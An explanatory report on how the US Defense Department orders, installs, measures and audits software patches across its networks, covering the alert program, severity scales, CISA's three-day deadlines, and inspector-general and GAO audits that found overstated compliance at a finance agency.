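# Patch deadlines and patch lag on US military networks, and what they predict about replacing a flawed AI model

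## Military networks and the steps from a known flaw to an installed patch

The US Department of Defense operates thousands of computer networks, and people keep finding vulnerabilities in the equipment on them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, firmware (the software built into a device) or hardware that an attacker could use, and a patch is a software change that removes one. The department sends its units alerts ordering them to deal with particular vulnerabilities by set dates. For about 25 years, auditors have checked whether units comply and have repeatedly found some that do not.

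The same networks now run artificial intelligence models. If one proved flawed, administrators would have to replace it everywhere it runs. It is an open question whether the department's record with patches predicts how long that would take.

### The networks

The department separates its networks by the most sensitive information each may carry. The unclassified network, NIPRNet, handles everyday work such as email and logistics. SIPRNet, the Secret network, carries tactical and operational information behind its own encryption equipment. Top Secret material travels on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. According to FedTech's *Q&A* (2022), JWICS began in the 1990s as a stand-alone system for secure videoconferences and grew into a complex network for intelligence work.

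The military also has isolated enclaves outside these three networks. These are small networks with no continuous link to anything that could deliver an update, such as those in a test laboratory or aboard a ship that is out of contact. The separation protects information but makes patching harder. Software companies normally publish patches on the internet, and machines on a classified network or in an enclave cannot download them directly. Somebody has to transfer the patch, which in an enclave may mean carrying in a disc.

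The most recent count of the Department of Defense's networks comes from a summary report by its Office of Inspector General, dated June 29, 2026 (DoW OIG, 2026). The department has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 5, 2025, and older reports from the same office carry the initials DoD OIG. The department's information network consists of more than 15,000 unclassified and classified networks and cloud environments. As of fiscal year 2025, these supported more than 3.2 million endpoints, 4 million computers and 145,000 mobile devices.

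Those figures are not quite consistent. The inspector general defines an endpoint as any device that connects to a network, from a server to a phone to a printer, so there should be at least as many endpoints as computers. But Federal News Network's *Cyber Command’s order creates ‘inflection point’ for DoDIN* put the number of endpoints at 3.5 million. The gap may come from different counting rules or dates. It matters because calculating the percentage of machines that have a patch requires a total, and the published totals are rough. They also combine classified and unclassified equipment.

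### Who orders, installs and audits

In the early years, no central authority could compel a unit to patch. Administrative inspections dealt with software updates and patches, and individual organizations decided whether, how and when to act, according to DoD Cyber Defense Command's own history. Today US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, issues the orders through a subordinate defensive headquarters. That headquarters began operating in January 2015 as Joint Force Headquarters-Department of Defense Information Network, or JFHQ-DODIN. On May 28, 2025, the Secretary of Defense raised its status and renamed it DoD Cyber Defense Command, according to *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command* (Mavica, 2026). Most of the audits and rules predate the change and use the old name.

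Under DoD Instruction 8531.01, *DoD Vulnerability Management* (2020), Cyber Command decides which vulnerabilities come first, orders components to act on them and tracks whether they have. A component is a military service, a defense agency, a combatant command or another major part of the department. Cyber Command's strongest power is to order a system off the department's network. DoD's manual *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023) repeats the duty to obey by requiring components to be able to carry out Cyber Command's alerts and patching directives on everything they own or operate. Contractors may do much of a component's other security work, but only the department's own organizations may do this task.

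The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) supplies the patches. In a May 2025 hearing, published as *Senate Hearing 119-163*, a speaker described DISA as the organization that provides and runs the department's secure networks, and JFHQ-DODIN as the one that protects them. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton took charge of both in October 2024. Under the 2020 instruction, DISA keeps a central repository of patches for approved software and makes it available on the department's major networks. Automated tools can retrieve patches from it, and administrators can download them by hand. DISA also checks where each patch came from and whether anyone has altered it, by accident or on purpose. These checks establish that a patch is genuine, but not that a particular radar or payroll system will still work after the patch is installed.

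The components are responsible for installing patches. Each must keep an inventory of its hardware and software, scan for missing patches, schedule and make the repairs, and report to the defensive headquarters what it has fixed and what risk it has accepted. For software that the central repository does not cover, the component must also find the patch and get it to the people who install it. A Cyber Command framework of September 2024 moved responsibility further down, making commanders and directors accountable for defending the networks they use, Federal News Network reported.

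Cryptographic equipment follows a separate channel, in which the National Security Agency manages the timelines for repairing flaws. On JWICS, the Top Secret network, the DIA schedules and conducts the evaluations of cybersecurity services, then selects which data it can release to Cyber Command. Cyber Command therefore sees this network less directly than the others.

When a component cannot patch in time, or decides that it should not, the authorizing official who approves the system's operation may accept the risk. The official usually does this by approving a plan of action and milestones, a document that sets out how and when someone will fix the machine and what protects it until then. A higher-level organization can also approve the plan. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025), which concerned a flawed remote-access product, found that JFHQ-DODIN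 itself had approved one organization's plan and had no process for ensuring that the organization carried out the protections in it.

Two bodies audit the whole process. The inspector general works inside the department with independent legal authority, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Both can examine machines and records and recommend changes, but neither can order a patch. The inspector general's June 2026 summary drew on 12 reports the office issued between March 2019 and May 2026.

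### Removing a flaw or containing it

The 2020 instruction distinguishes remediation, which removes a vulnerability, from mitigation, which lowers its impact but leaves it in place. Installing a patch or deleting the flawed program is remediation. Blocking outside traffic to a flawed server or switching off the feature that contains the flaw is mitigation, because an attacker who gets past these measures can still reach the flaw.

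Mitigation can be the right choice because it is often quicker than a patch, and sometimes no patch exists yet. But a component that has "addressed" all its vulnerabilities may have removed every one or only made them harder to exploit. DoW OIG's 2026 summary also uses "mitigate" in places where it seems to cover both patches and workarounds, so readers need to check what evidence the auditors accepted before interpreting a count of mitigated vulnerabilities.

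### Six dates

An invented case shows the main dates between the disclosure of a flaw and a verified repair. On March 1 a researcher discloses a flaw in a mail server. On March 8 the server's developer releases a patch. On March 12 the department issues an alert with a mitigation date of April 2, by which each affected machine must have either the patch or an approved plan of action. An administrator at one base installs the patch on April 20. On May 4 a scan of the base's network no longer finds the flaw, which verifies the installation.

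How late was this base? The answer depends on which two of the six dates one compares.

| From | To | Days | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw made public, March 1 | Patch installed, April 20 | 50 | Time in which anyone who read of the flaw could use it here |
| Patch released, March 8 | Patch installed, April 20 | 43 | Time the base went without an available repair |
| Patch released, March 8 | Installation verified, May 4 | 57 | Time until the department had evidence of the repair |
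| Alert issued, March 12 | Patch installed, April 20 | 39 | Response to the order |
| Mitigation date, April 2 | Patch installed, April 20 | 18 | Lateness against the order |

Every row describes the same repair on the same machine, but the largest figure is more than three times the smallest. Two equally quick organizations could therefore report very different delays if they measured different intervals. On its own, "patch lag" means the time from a patch's release to its verified installation, as in the third row. Many audits measure a different interval, often because they had no record of one of the dates.

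These events can happen in a different order. Companies often announce a flaw and release its patch on the same day. Attackers may also find a vulnerability before the maker knows of it (a zero-day), in which case the danger starts before the first date in the table. The time between announcement and attack has also shrunk. DoW OIG warned in 2026 that adversaries can target a newly known weakness within hours. For a defender facing an attack that fast, the 50 days in the first row matter more than the 18 days in the last.

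When a scan confirms a patch depends on the scanner's schedule as well as the administrator's speed. Under the 2020 instruction, components compare successive scans to confirm a repair, and they rescan previously affected systems monthly. If an administrator installs a patch the day after a scan, nearly a month can pass before the next scan confirms it. Some scans are authenticated, meaning that the scanner logs on to the machine and reads what is installed, and others probe the machine from outside. A scan is better evidence than an administrator's report because it tests the machine, but the scanner may not reach a laptop in a drawer or a server in an isolated enclave.

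A network has many machines, and the pair of dates does not show how many of them remain unpatched. Suppose the mail server runs at 1,000 sites. Administrators patch 900 copies by the mitigation date of April 2 and another 80 by the end of May, and 20 remain unpatched at the end of the year. The department could then report that 90 percent of the machines met the date, while an auditor reported that the flaw was still on the network nine months after the patch came out, and both would be correct. The machines still unpatched after the mitigation date form the overdue tail, which has 100 machines on April 3 and 20 at the end of the year. A speaker at the 2025 U.S. Senate hearing observed that an adversary needs only one successful breach, so the tail deserves separate attention.

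Averages tend to hide unpatched machines. The 2020 instruction tells components to compute their "mean time to patch" but doesn't define when the measured time starts or stops. If a component averages only over machines it has patched, the 20 stragglers drop out of the calculation, and the mean makes patching look faster than it is.

### Severity scores and category codes

Components must work on the worst vulnerabilities first. DoD ranks them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public standard that scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. The department added its own descriptions of the harm in these bands. It calls the effect of a high-scoring flaw "catastrophic" and the effect of a critical one "cataclysmic," which its glossary defines as "above and beyond catastrophic."

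A score can combine three kinds of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, temporal metrics describe what changes over the flaw's lifetime, and environmental metrics depend on where the machine is and how people use it. The same flaw could therefore deserve a higher score on an internet-facing mail server than on one in a locked laboratory, a difference that the base score alone does not reflect.

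The instruction directs components to the National Vulnerability Database for base scores, but the civilian agency that maintains it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has fallen behind. On April 15, 2026, NIST announced that it would add severity scores and product data only to flaws that meet its priority criteria, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*. The rest stay in the database without that analysis. NIST also moved its backlog of flaws published before March 1, 2026 into a category it calls "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). For flaws in either group, a component has to take a score from elsewhere or work one out itself, which the instruction allows for by pointing to a public calculator.

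Audits also use an older scale, the Category I, II and III codes, with Category I the most severe. DISA's *Vendor STIG Process* (2025) gives the current definitions. Exploiting a Category I weakness will directly and immediately cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, meaning secrets get out, a system stops working, or someone corrupts its data. Exploiting a Category II weakness could cause such a loss, and a Category III weakness degrades the measures that protect against it.

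DISA still applies the codes in its Security Technical Implementation Guides, which list required settings for particular products. A check might test whether a computer's Bluetooth is switched off. A fully patched machine can therefore fail a Category I check because of one wrong setting. The codes also sort weaknesses into three levels by how directly harm would follow, while the scoring system combines several measurements into one number. Category I therefore cannot be converted into a score of 9 or more, and an audit that counts Category I findings may be counting bad settings, missing patches or both.

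## What the alert program orders, and by when

### Origins of the program

The alert program grew out of an exercise and a real break-in. In June 1997, in an exercise named Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team posed as an enemy and entered Defense Department networks with publicly available hacking tools. In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. A patch existed, but the computers' administrators had not installed it. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise and traced it to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel.

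On December 30, 1999, the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued the first department-wide alert policy. It directed DISA to run a database through which units would receive alerts, acknowledge them and report what they had done. For each alert, a component had to report how many machines the flaw affected, how many complied and how many had waivers. The policy became the basis of the Information Assurance Vulnerability Management (IAVM) program.

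The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services built further rules on the policy, so a Marine administrator worked under several layers of rules at once. The Joint Chiefs' *Information Assurance (IA) and Computer Network Defense (CND)* (2004) replaced an instruction of May 2001 and applied to the services, combatant commands, defense agencies and Coast Guard. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Information Assurance/Vulnerability Management (IAVM) Program* (2008) cites a Joint Chiefs manual and earlier Marine Corps messages, the oldest from March 1998.

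Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations issued the alerts until June 2010, when US Cyber Command took over, according to DoD OIG's *Improvements Are Needed to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service* (2012), an audit of the department's accounting agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 6510.01F* (2011) set out what components had to do under the program, and they still marked it as current in June 2015.

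The argument for central orders is that military networks are connected. In March 2011 the head of Cyber Command told the House Armed Services Committee that unapplied patches caused more trouble than he liked to admit, especially when "a risk to one is a risk shared by all." An intruder who gets in through one unpatched server may be able to reach machines whose owners patched on time.

### Alerts, bulletins and technical advisories

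The program uses three kinds of notice. Cody Dumont of Tenable, a company that makes vulnerability scanners, describes them by the risk each one addresses:

| Notice | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| Information Assurance Vulnerability Alert (IAVA) | An immediate and potentially severe threat, for which corrective action has the highest priority |
| Information Assurance Vulnerability Bulletin (IAVB) | No immediate threat, but enough risk that leaving the flaw alone could make matters worse |
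| Technical advisory | Generally a low risk |

A unit's duties depend on the notice. A checklist on STIG Viewer, a website that republishes the department's security checks, is based on rules from 2001 and 2004. It requires a unit to appoint a primary and a secondary representative for the program in writing. The unit must also acknowledge alerts and bulletins promptly and pass notices and repair instructions down to its subordinate organizations. Those organizations must comply with each alert or carry out a mitigation plan, and report compliance for each machine in a central database, the Vulnerability Management System. The unit must check their compliance.

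The checklist requires units to acknowledge bulletins, but it requires them to comply or make a plan only for alerts. Neither requirement mentions technical advisories. A unit could therefore leave a flaw announced in a bulletin unpatched for a year without missing an alert deadline, and statistics on alert compliance don't include such flaws.

Acknowledgement is also weak evidence of patching. It shows that someone received the notice, but a unit can acknowledge an alert on the first day and patch nothing for weeks.

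### Alert 2011-A-0078

DoD OIG's 2012 audit gives the issue date and the deadline for one alert, which shows how long units had to comply. Cyber Command's staff told the auditors that they learned of new flaws from the security company Symantec and from open sources, then issued alerts for those that posed an immediate and severe threat to the department's networks. Cyber Command issued one of these alerts, 2011-A-0078, on June 16, 2011. The flaw could let an attacker mount a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users.

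Each component had until the alert's mitigation date, July 7, 2011, to patch its vulnerable systems or have an approved plan of action and milestones for them. That was 21 days from the alert, regardless of when the patch had come out. Components reported their status in the Vulnerability Management System, where Cyber Command tracked it.

The alert's number also gives a rough idea of the workload. If Cyber Command numbered its alerts in order through the year, it had issued 78 in about 24 weeks, or a little over three a week. If each allowed three weeks, a unit would have had about ten open at any time. Not every alert would have affected every unit, but somebody had to check each one against the unit's inventory. This estimate is inferred from a single alert's number and a 21-day deadline that the auditors did not present as typical.

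### Other military deadlines

Few other deadlines are public. Cyber Command posts its notices on its website and enters them in the Vulnerability Management System. The dates of alert 2011-A-0078 are public because the inspector general released the audit, with some figures blacked out.

A schedule that gives less time to fix more serious flaws would most likely be in the program's manual, Joint Staff manual 6510.02. The Joint Staff appears not to have published the manual, so it is unclear whether such a schedule exists. DoD OIG's 2012 audit listed several weaknesses in the program's guidance, including that the vice director of the Joint Staff had cancelled the manual then in force.

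One weakness of manual 6510.02 did become public. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs revise it to include requirements for dealing with vulnerabilities that red teams had found, ExecutiveGov reported. Red teams are groups the department authorizes to attack its own networks as a test. The recommendation suggests that a red team could find and use a flaw without the manual requiring anyone to fix it by a set date.

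### The 2020 instruction

DoD Instruction 8531.01, effective September 15, 2020, is the main public rule on how components should handle vulnerabilities. It lays out a five-step cycle: identification, analysis, reporting, remediation or mitigation, and verification.

Components find flaws mainly by scanning, but they also run mock attacks, assess security controls and review old incident reports. Outside researchers can report flaws through a public disclosure program. The instruction also covers the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for a time so that intelligence agencies or the military can use it. While the government keeps a flaw secret, the maker may have no reason to write a patch. Cyber Command helps components plan mitigations for flaws that enter this process.

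In the analysis step, the component estimates what it would lose by doing nothing and ranks the flaw by its severity score. It then writes a report. Components must report every vulnerability "immediately upon discovery," but the report needs to contain only one or more of six items, such as the flaw's name, its score and the date of discovery. A component could therefore leave out the date and still comply, which would leave anyone measuring the delay from discovery to repair without a starting point.

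The choice between removing a flaw and containing it is up to the component, case by case. The instruction lists the quantities to weigh, and they come from a standard method of pricing risk:

single loss expectancy = asset value × exposure factor

annualized loss expectancy = single loss expectancy × annual rate of occurrence

The exposure factor is the share of the asset's value that one successful attack would destroy. Suppose a payroll server is worth $400,000 and an attack would destroy a quarter of its value. The single loss expectancy is then $100,000. If the administrators expect one such attack every five years, the annual rate is 0.2 and the expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a patch that costs $5,000 in testing and downtime is worth installing. But the result depends heavily on the attack rate, which nobody knows for a new flaw, and it is hard to put a dollar value on a radar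 that a crew needs in combat.

The instruction also requires components to keep patching metrics, including mean time to patch, "average patch deployment success rate" and "average vulnerability exposure." It doesn't define the last two. A success rate can be high while machines remain exposed. If an automated tool tries to patch 950 of a component's 1,000 machines and succeeds on 931, its success rate is 98 percent, but 69 machines still lack the patch. The department's senior information security officer is responsible for specifying how components should calculate such metrics.

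The instruction sets no number of days for fixing any flaw, even a critical one. Deadlines come from Cyber Command's individual orders and from the patch schedule plan that each component must write. The instruction's list of acronyms includes neither IAVM nor IAVA, so alerts presumably count among the "orders and directives" that it authorizes Cyber Command to issue.

A practical argument for leaving the number out is that some systems take longer to patch than others. A web server can often be patched overnight, while a ship's control system may have to wait until the ship is in port, so a single deadline would be too long for the server or impossible for the ship. But without a common deadline, outsiders such as auditors have to find the date in the particular alert or the component's own plan before they can judge whether a component was late.

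### The power to disconnect

Under the instruction, Cyber Command may order a system's "disconnection from DODIN transport services," among other measures. DODIN is the department's information network, and its transport services are the links that carry data between sites.

Disconnection is a form of mitigation. The machine keeps running with its flaw, but attackers can no longer reach it over the disconnected links. Neither can its users or the automated tools that would send it the missing patch. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for an office file server. For a system that passes targeting data, disconnection could do more harm than the flaw, so the threat of disconnection is less believable for the systems with the highest stakes.

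The instruction sets no trigger for Cyber Command to use its power to disconnect, such as a severity score or a number of days overdue. Having this power doesn't mean Cyber Command has used it. Components must also find noncompliant devices, take physical or remote control of them and bring them into compliance.

### Calls for faster patching in 2026

It is unclear whether the 2020 instruction is still current. In 2026, the officials responsible for military networks called for faster patching but did not announce a new deadline in days.

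DoW OIG's June 2026 summary concluded that officials must reconsider their timelines for handling vulnerabilities and patches. It cited tests in which an AI model from an unnamed developer found more than 10,000 high and critical vulnerabilities and developed exploits for every major operating system and web browser. The inspector general also urged the department to enforce "required mitigation timelines," which implies that deadlines exist, but did not specify them.

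In a September speech, Lieutenant General Stanton, who runs both DISA and the cyber defense command, said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades and could no longer defer patches or operating-system upgrades (Lawrence 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*). He said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had grown tenfold, and that attackers can use AI to chain together several seemingly insignificant flaws and do serious damage. If he is right, this undermines the practice of fixing the worst flaws first, because a flaw that prompted only a bulletin could be part of such an attack.

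Executive Order 14409, a presidential order, gave the Secretary of War 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of the department's information systems, according to *30 Days to Prioritize*, a commentary by Brenton, an executive at the technology company Tyto Athene. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive systems, had the same 30 days to prioritize the defense of those systems. Neither deadline was for installing patches. Brenton expected the order to lead to data requests, reviews and changes in funding priorities.

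### The civilian deadlines

Civilian agencies do have public deadlines, and in June 2026 the shortest became three days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets them through binding operational directives, which federal agencies must follow. For systems reachable from the internet, its 2019 directive allowed 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In 2021 CISA added a catalog of flaws that attackers were known to be using, each with its own due date. The directive CISA (2026) announced on June 10 built on both.

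CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four yes-or-no questions. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control? Four such questions have 16 possible sets of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a center that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists the deadline for every one. They reduce to four rules:

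| Risk factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation alone, or any two factors except automation with total control | 14 days |
| Public exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| None, or total control alone | The next major upgrade or rebuild |

In some three-day cases, the agency must also check the machine for signs that an attacker has already broken in. This applies when attackers are known to be using the flaw, the flaw gives them total control, and at least one of the other two factors is present. A patch does not remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

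CISA found that only 1 percent of agencies' vulnerabilities required a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it believed agencies could meet it. The directive speeds up a small share of repairs by letting most of the others wait. Stanton's warning about chained flaws is an argument against this approach, because an attacker might combine several flaws that each seemed safe to defer.

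In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that the directive does not deal with flaws that have no patch. They also doubted that an organization could always verify whether an attack can be automated or how much control it would give the attacker.

An agency may be able to meet the deadline without a patch. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that an agency can fix the vulnerable product, disable it or take it off the internet within three calendar days. Wiley Rein's lawyers read CISA's guidance more strictly. In their reading, agencies should install the available patch by default and contact CISA if they have severe difficulty doing so. Either way, a record of civilian agencies meeting the deadline would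 not by itself show that they had installed patches within three days.

Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new timelines, but CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the fall. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on Tuesday, October 27, that agencies had two days left to comply with an order to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

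### Whether the civilian deadlines bind the military

According to the directive, CISA's directives do not by law apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the Department of War or the intelligence agencies operate, although CISA's announcement refers to "all federal agencies." National security systems include those that handle classified information, so SIPRNet and JWICS are exempt. Despite the word "certain," ordinary military office systems appear to be exempt too, because Butera said that CISA's authority extends only to the civilian executive branch. CISA would like military organizations to follow the directive as good practice, but nothing in it compels them to.

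Even if the department adopted the same rules voluntarily, they would rarely require a three-day fix on a classified network. A machine that outsiders cannot reach over a public network fails the exposure test, so only eight of the 16 cases can apply to it. Only one of those eight carries the three-day deadline, and it covers a flaw that attackers are known to be using, that they can exploit automatically, and that gives them total control. The department would have 14 days to fix other known exploited flaws on that machine. A flaw outside the catalog would have to be fixed within 60 days or could wait for the next upgrade, depending on the case.

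## What counts as compliance with an alert

To comply with an alert, a component has until the mitigation date to patch each affected machine or put it on an approved plan of action and milestones. Only the patch removes the flaw. People also call a machine "compliant" when someone has reported it as fixed, or when a scan no longer finds the flaw. A compliance rate of 95 percent can therefore refer to machines that are patched, on a plan, reported as fixed, or clear on a scan.

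| What "compliant" means | Evidence | Why the machine may still be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | The patch is on the machine | A later change to the machine can undo the patch |
| Covered by a plan | An official's signature | The flaw stays until someone carries out the repair |
| Reported as done | An entry in a central database | The entry may be wrong |
| Confirmed by a scan | The scanner no longer finds the flaw | The scanner may have missed the machine |

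Suppose an alert affects 200 servers at one base, and the patch would break the program they run. The day before the mitigation date, the authorizing official signs a plan covering all 200. The base reports that it has patched none of the servers and that all 200 are covered by the plan. It has complied fully with the alert, but a scan the next morning would still find the flaw on every server.

*Improvements Are Needed to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service Information Assurance* (2012), the Department of Defense Inspector General audit that disclosed the dates of alert 2011-A-0078, uses "compliant" and "remediation" in ways that are easy to confuse. Its glossary defines a compliant machine as one with a permanent fix, but counts preparing a plan as remediation. Under the department's 2020 instruction, remediation has to remove the flaw, so a plan alone would not qualify.

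### Plans of action and accepted risk

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the designated approving authority (now called the authorizing official) must approve and date each plan of action. This brings unpatched machines to management's attention. A component must get the plan approved by the mitigation date, but the plan sets its own date for the repair, so a machine can go unpatched for months without breaching the alert.

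Plans are also part of the Department of Defense's general rules on risk. A 2014 instruction required every system to have an authorizing official and a plan of action for its known vulnerabilities. The department's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* replaced that instruction in July 2022.

One reason to let this official decide is that someone close to a system knows what harm an outage or a failed patch would do. But other units share the risk, and the official may have a stake in the decision. At the finance agency that the inspector general audited in 2012, the chief information officer both ran the alert program and approved the exceptions to it.

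A signature also doesn't show that anyone has put the promised protections in place. The inspector general found this gap in the Ivanti case.

### An agency that reported 100 percent

The Department of Defense Inspector General chose to audit the Defense Finance and Accounting Service because it had many machines and was reporting 100 percent compliance on most alerts. The agency reported having about 15,000 machines in August 2011, and its unclassified network carried financial records and personal information. The audit is a good test of one agency's nearly perfect record, but it can't show how common false reports were elsewhere.

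The auditors drew their sample from 107 alerts issued between January 2009 and June 2011. They took all 39 in Category I, the most severe, and a random 20 of the 68 in Category II. The Category II list changed during the audit, so they did not project the results beyond the sample. The August scan covered 55 of the 59 sampled alerts, because newer alerts had replaced three and one was left out by mistake. By October, newer alerts had replaced five more.

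The agency had reported every affected machine as compliant for these alerts, and all the mitigation dates fell before July 15, 2011. Its staff scanned the unclassified network twice while the auditors watched.

| | August 2011 | October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts covered by the scan | 55 | 50 |
| Alerts with flaws still on the network | 32 | 31 |
| Machines with at least one flaw | 430 | 594 |
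| Flaws, counted on each machine | 1,007 | 1,189 |

Of the 1,007 flaws in the August scan, 507 were still there in October, on 199 machines. None of those machines was on a plan of action, and each was more than three months past the mitigation date. The other 500 flaws did not appear in the October results, but the agency may not have patched them all, because the October scan no longer covered five of the alerts.

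The total rose even though the second scan covered fewer alerts. By subtraction, 682 of the October flaws had not appeared in August, though the deadlines for their alerts had all passed before either scan. The auditors did not explain the increase. The agency said the number of machines on its network could change many times a day, so some may have been disconnected in August. Administrators may also have rebuilt others from old software that lacked the patches.

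These numbers are a small share of the network. The 430 machines in the August scan were just under 3 percent of about 15,000. The agency seems to have patched most of its machines against the sampled flaws, and a report of 97 percent would have been roughly right. But its report of 100 percent hid several hundred vulnerable machines from Cyber Command, which used the reports to decide where to follow up.

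### How the agency arrived at its figures

The auditors compared 51 alerts that the agency had reported as fully compliant between September 2010 and August 2011 with its internal compliance reports. For 42 of them, the internal reports listed machines that were not compliant. For one February 2011 alert, 245 machines lacked the patch. Because the agency reported full compliance, its staff did not have to prepare plans for these machines.

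A rule in the agency's written procedure partly explained this. Once 99 percent of the affected machines were compliant, staff changed the figure in the central database to 100 percent. With about 15,000 machines, this allowed up to 150 to go without a patch or a plan. The limit applied to each alert separately, so the machines left out could differ from one alert to the next. The rule doesn't seem to explain the February case, because 245 is more than 1 percent of 15,000.

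The counts of affected machines were also unreliable. For 28 of 52 alerts, the agency could not support the number it had reported. Staff periodically counted every machine on the network and entered that total as the number affected. They entered the same total for 16 alerts between May 2010 and June 2011.

Calculating compliance across every machine on the network, rather than only those affected by the flaw, can overstate it. Suppose a flaw affects 2,000 servers and 100 of them lack the patch. The true rate is 95 percent, but measured against all 15,000 machines on the network it is 99.3 percent, which passes the 99 percent threshold. The audit does not establish whether staff combined the two practices.

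The agency's plans of action were also late or missing. It had reported that plans covered machines affected by 18 of the 52 alerts, but it could produce plans for only 11, and the chief information officer had approved none of those by the mitigation date. One approval came 25 days late. For two of the other seven alerts, staff said they had not needed a plan because they had deployed the patches but reported this a day late. Another four alerts dated from 2009, when the agency had no central file for plans, and it did not provide a plan for the last alert.

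### The agency's reply and the changes that followed

In February 2012 the agency told the auditors that 19 of the 507 flaws, on 12 of the 199 machines, were false positives. The auditors did not check this, but even if the agency was right, 488 flaws remained on 187 machines.

The agency also argued that leaving up to 1 percent of flaws unfixed carried minimal risk because it had other defenses, including firewalls, intrusion detection and security software on each machine. Cyber Command's staff replied that patching is the first line of defense and that a network loses protection when any layer is missing. The auditors knew of no break-in. The agency may have been right about the risk, but a plan of action is the place to make that argument. If the agency had described these defenses in plans and gotten the plans approved on time, it would have complied without patching the machines.

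The agency's deputy director for strategy and support said that a subordinate had introduced the threshold without authority and without the chief information officer's knowledge. The inspector general accepted this response. However, the threshold was in the agency's written guidance, so it was more than one employee's informal shortcut.

On December 21, 2011, the agency changed its procedures to require 100 percent compliance before it reported an alert as closed. Staff also had to patch any machine that a scan flagged or track it with a plan. The auditors were only partly satisfied with two other changes. The new procedures required the chief information officer to receive plans before the mitigation date, but did not clearly require approval by then. The procedures also did not require staff to get their counts of affected machines from compliance reports and system administrators.

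In December 2011, Cyber Command began setting a deadline in its alerts for flaws that a component discovered after the mitigation date. Earlier alerts had no such deadline, although Cyber Command's staff said components should patch those flaws or put them on a plan immediately. The deadline matters for machines that join a network late or lose a patch.

The agency asked the inspector general not to release the report publicly because doing so might attract more attacks on its network. Audits that measure how long flaws have gone unpatched raise the same concern, and many of their findings are still secret.

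### Missing reports in 2000 and 2001

Ten years earlier, only two of the four military services, the Navy and the Marine Corps, were giving DISA the compliance information that the alert policy required. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2001), the Department of Defense Inspector General reported this in *DoD Compliance With the Information Assurance Vulnerability Alert Policy*, issued on December 1, 2000, less than a year after the first department-wide alert policy. The program had sent out only 27 alerts since 1998, so the volume of reporting was probably not the main obstacle.

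GAO concluded that the reports were incomplete and possibly inaccurate, so the department could not tell whether critical systems were still open to known attacks. The department had reported that over 94 percent of its 118 confirmed intrusions in 1999 exploited weaknesses that units could have fixed by following published alerts and other guidance.

Officials told GAO that some units may have made the repairs and later undone them by accident while modifying or upgrading a system. A compliance report that was accurate when filed could therefore become wrong. Outside checks did little to catch this. The services and the National Security Agency completed more than 150 vulnerability assessments in 2000, but generally only when a commander or a service's auditors asked for one. The assessment teams usually did not verify that anyone had corrected the weaknesses they found.

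GAO recommended procedures for consistent and complete reporting on the repairs that alerts required, and the Department of Defense agreed. But the department's Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001) predicted that the department would have great difficulty that year producing comprehensive security assessments that auditors could validate.

### Seven tasks that nobody had to report on

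In October 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered commanders to carry out 17 tasks to remove preventable weaknesses from the department's networks. The department's chief information officer oversaw ten of them, but the order put nobody in charge of overseeing the other seven or reporting on their progress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found that the department did not know how far its components had got with those seven.

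Keeping servers and network devices up to date with all current patches was one of the ten tasks that the chief information officer oversaw, not one of the seven. The seven included disabling web links in email, physically securing network equipment and rehearsing the response to an attack. GAO learned that DISA had disabled the links on its own mail server, which covered the components using that service, but nobody knew whether the links had been disabled for components that used other email services.

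The chief information officer's staff said that lower levels of command could track some of these tasks better. GAO agreed, but found that the lower levels passed no information up. Some units may well have finished all seven tasks, but GAO found that the department couldn't tell which ones had.

The department had figures for the other ten tasks. Its goal was 90 percent implementation by the end of fiscal year 2018, and it met its targets on six. GAO named one of the four that fell short, a task on security software for individual computers, but the details of the four are classified, so the public cannot tell whether the patching task met its target. Officials blamed the shortfalls on aging equipment that could not support every task. They had not required components to set completion dates, because they believed components would carry out an order signed by the Deputy Secretary.

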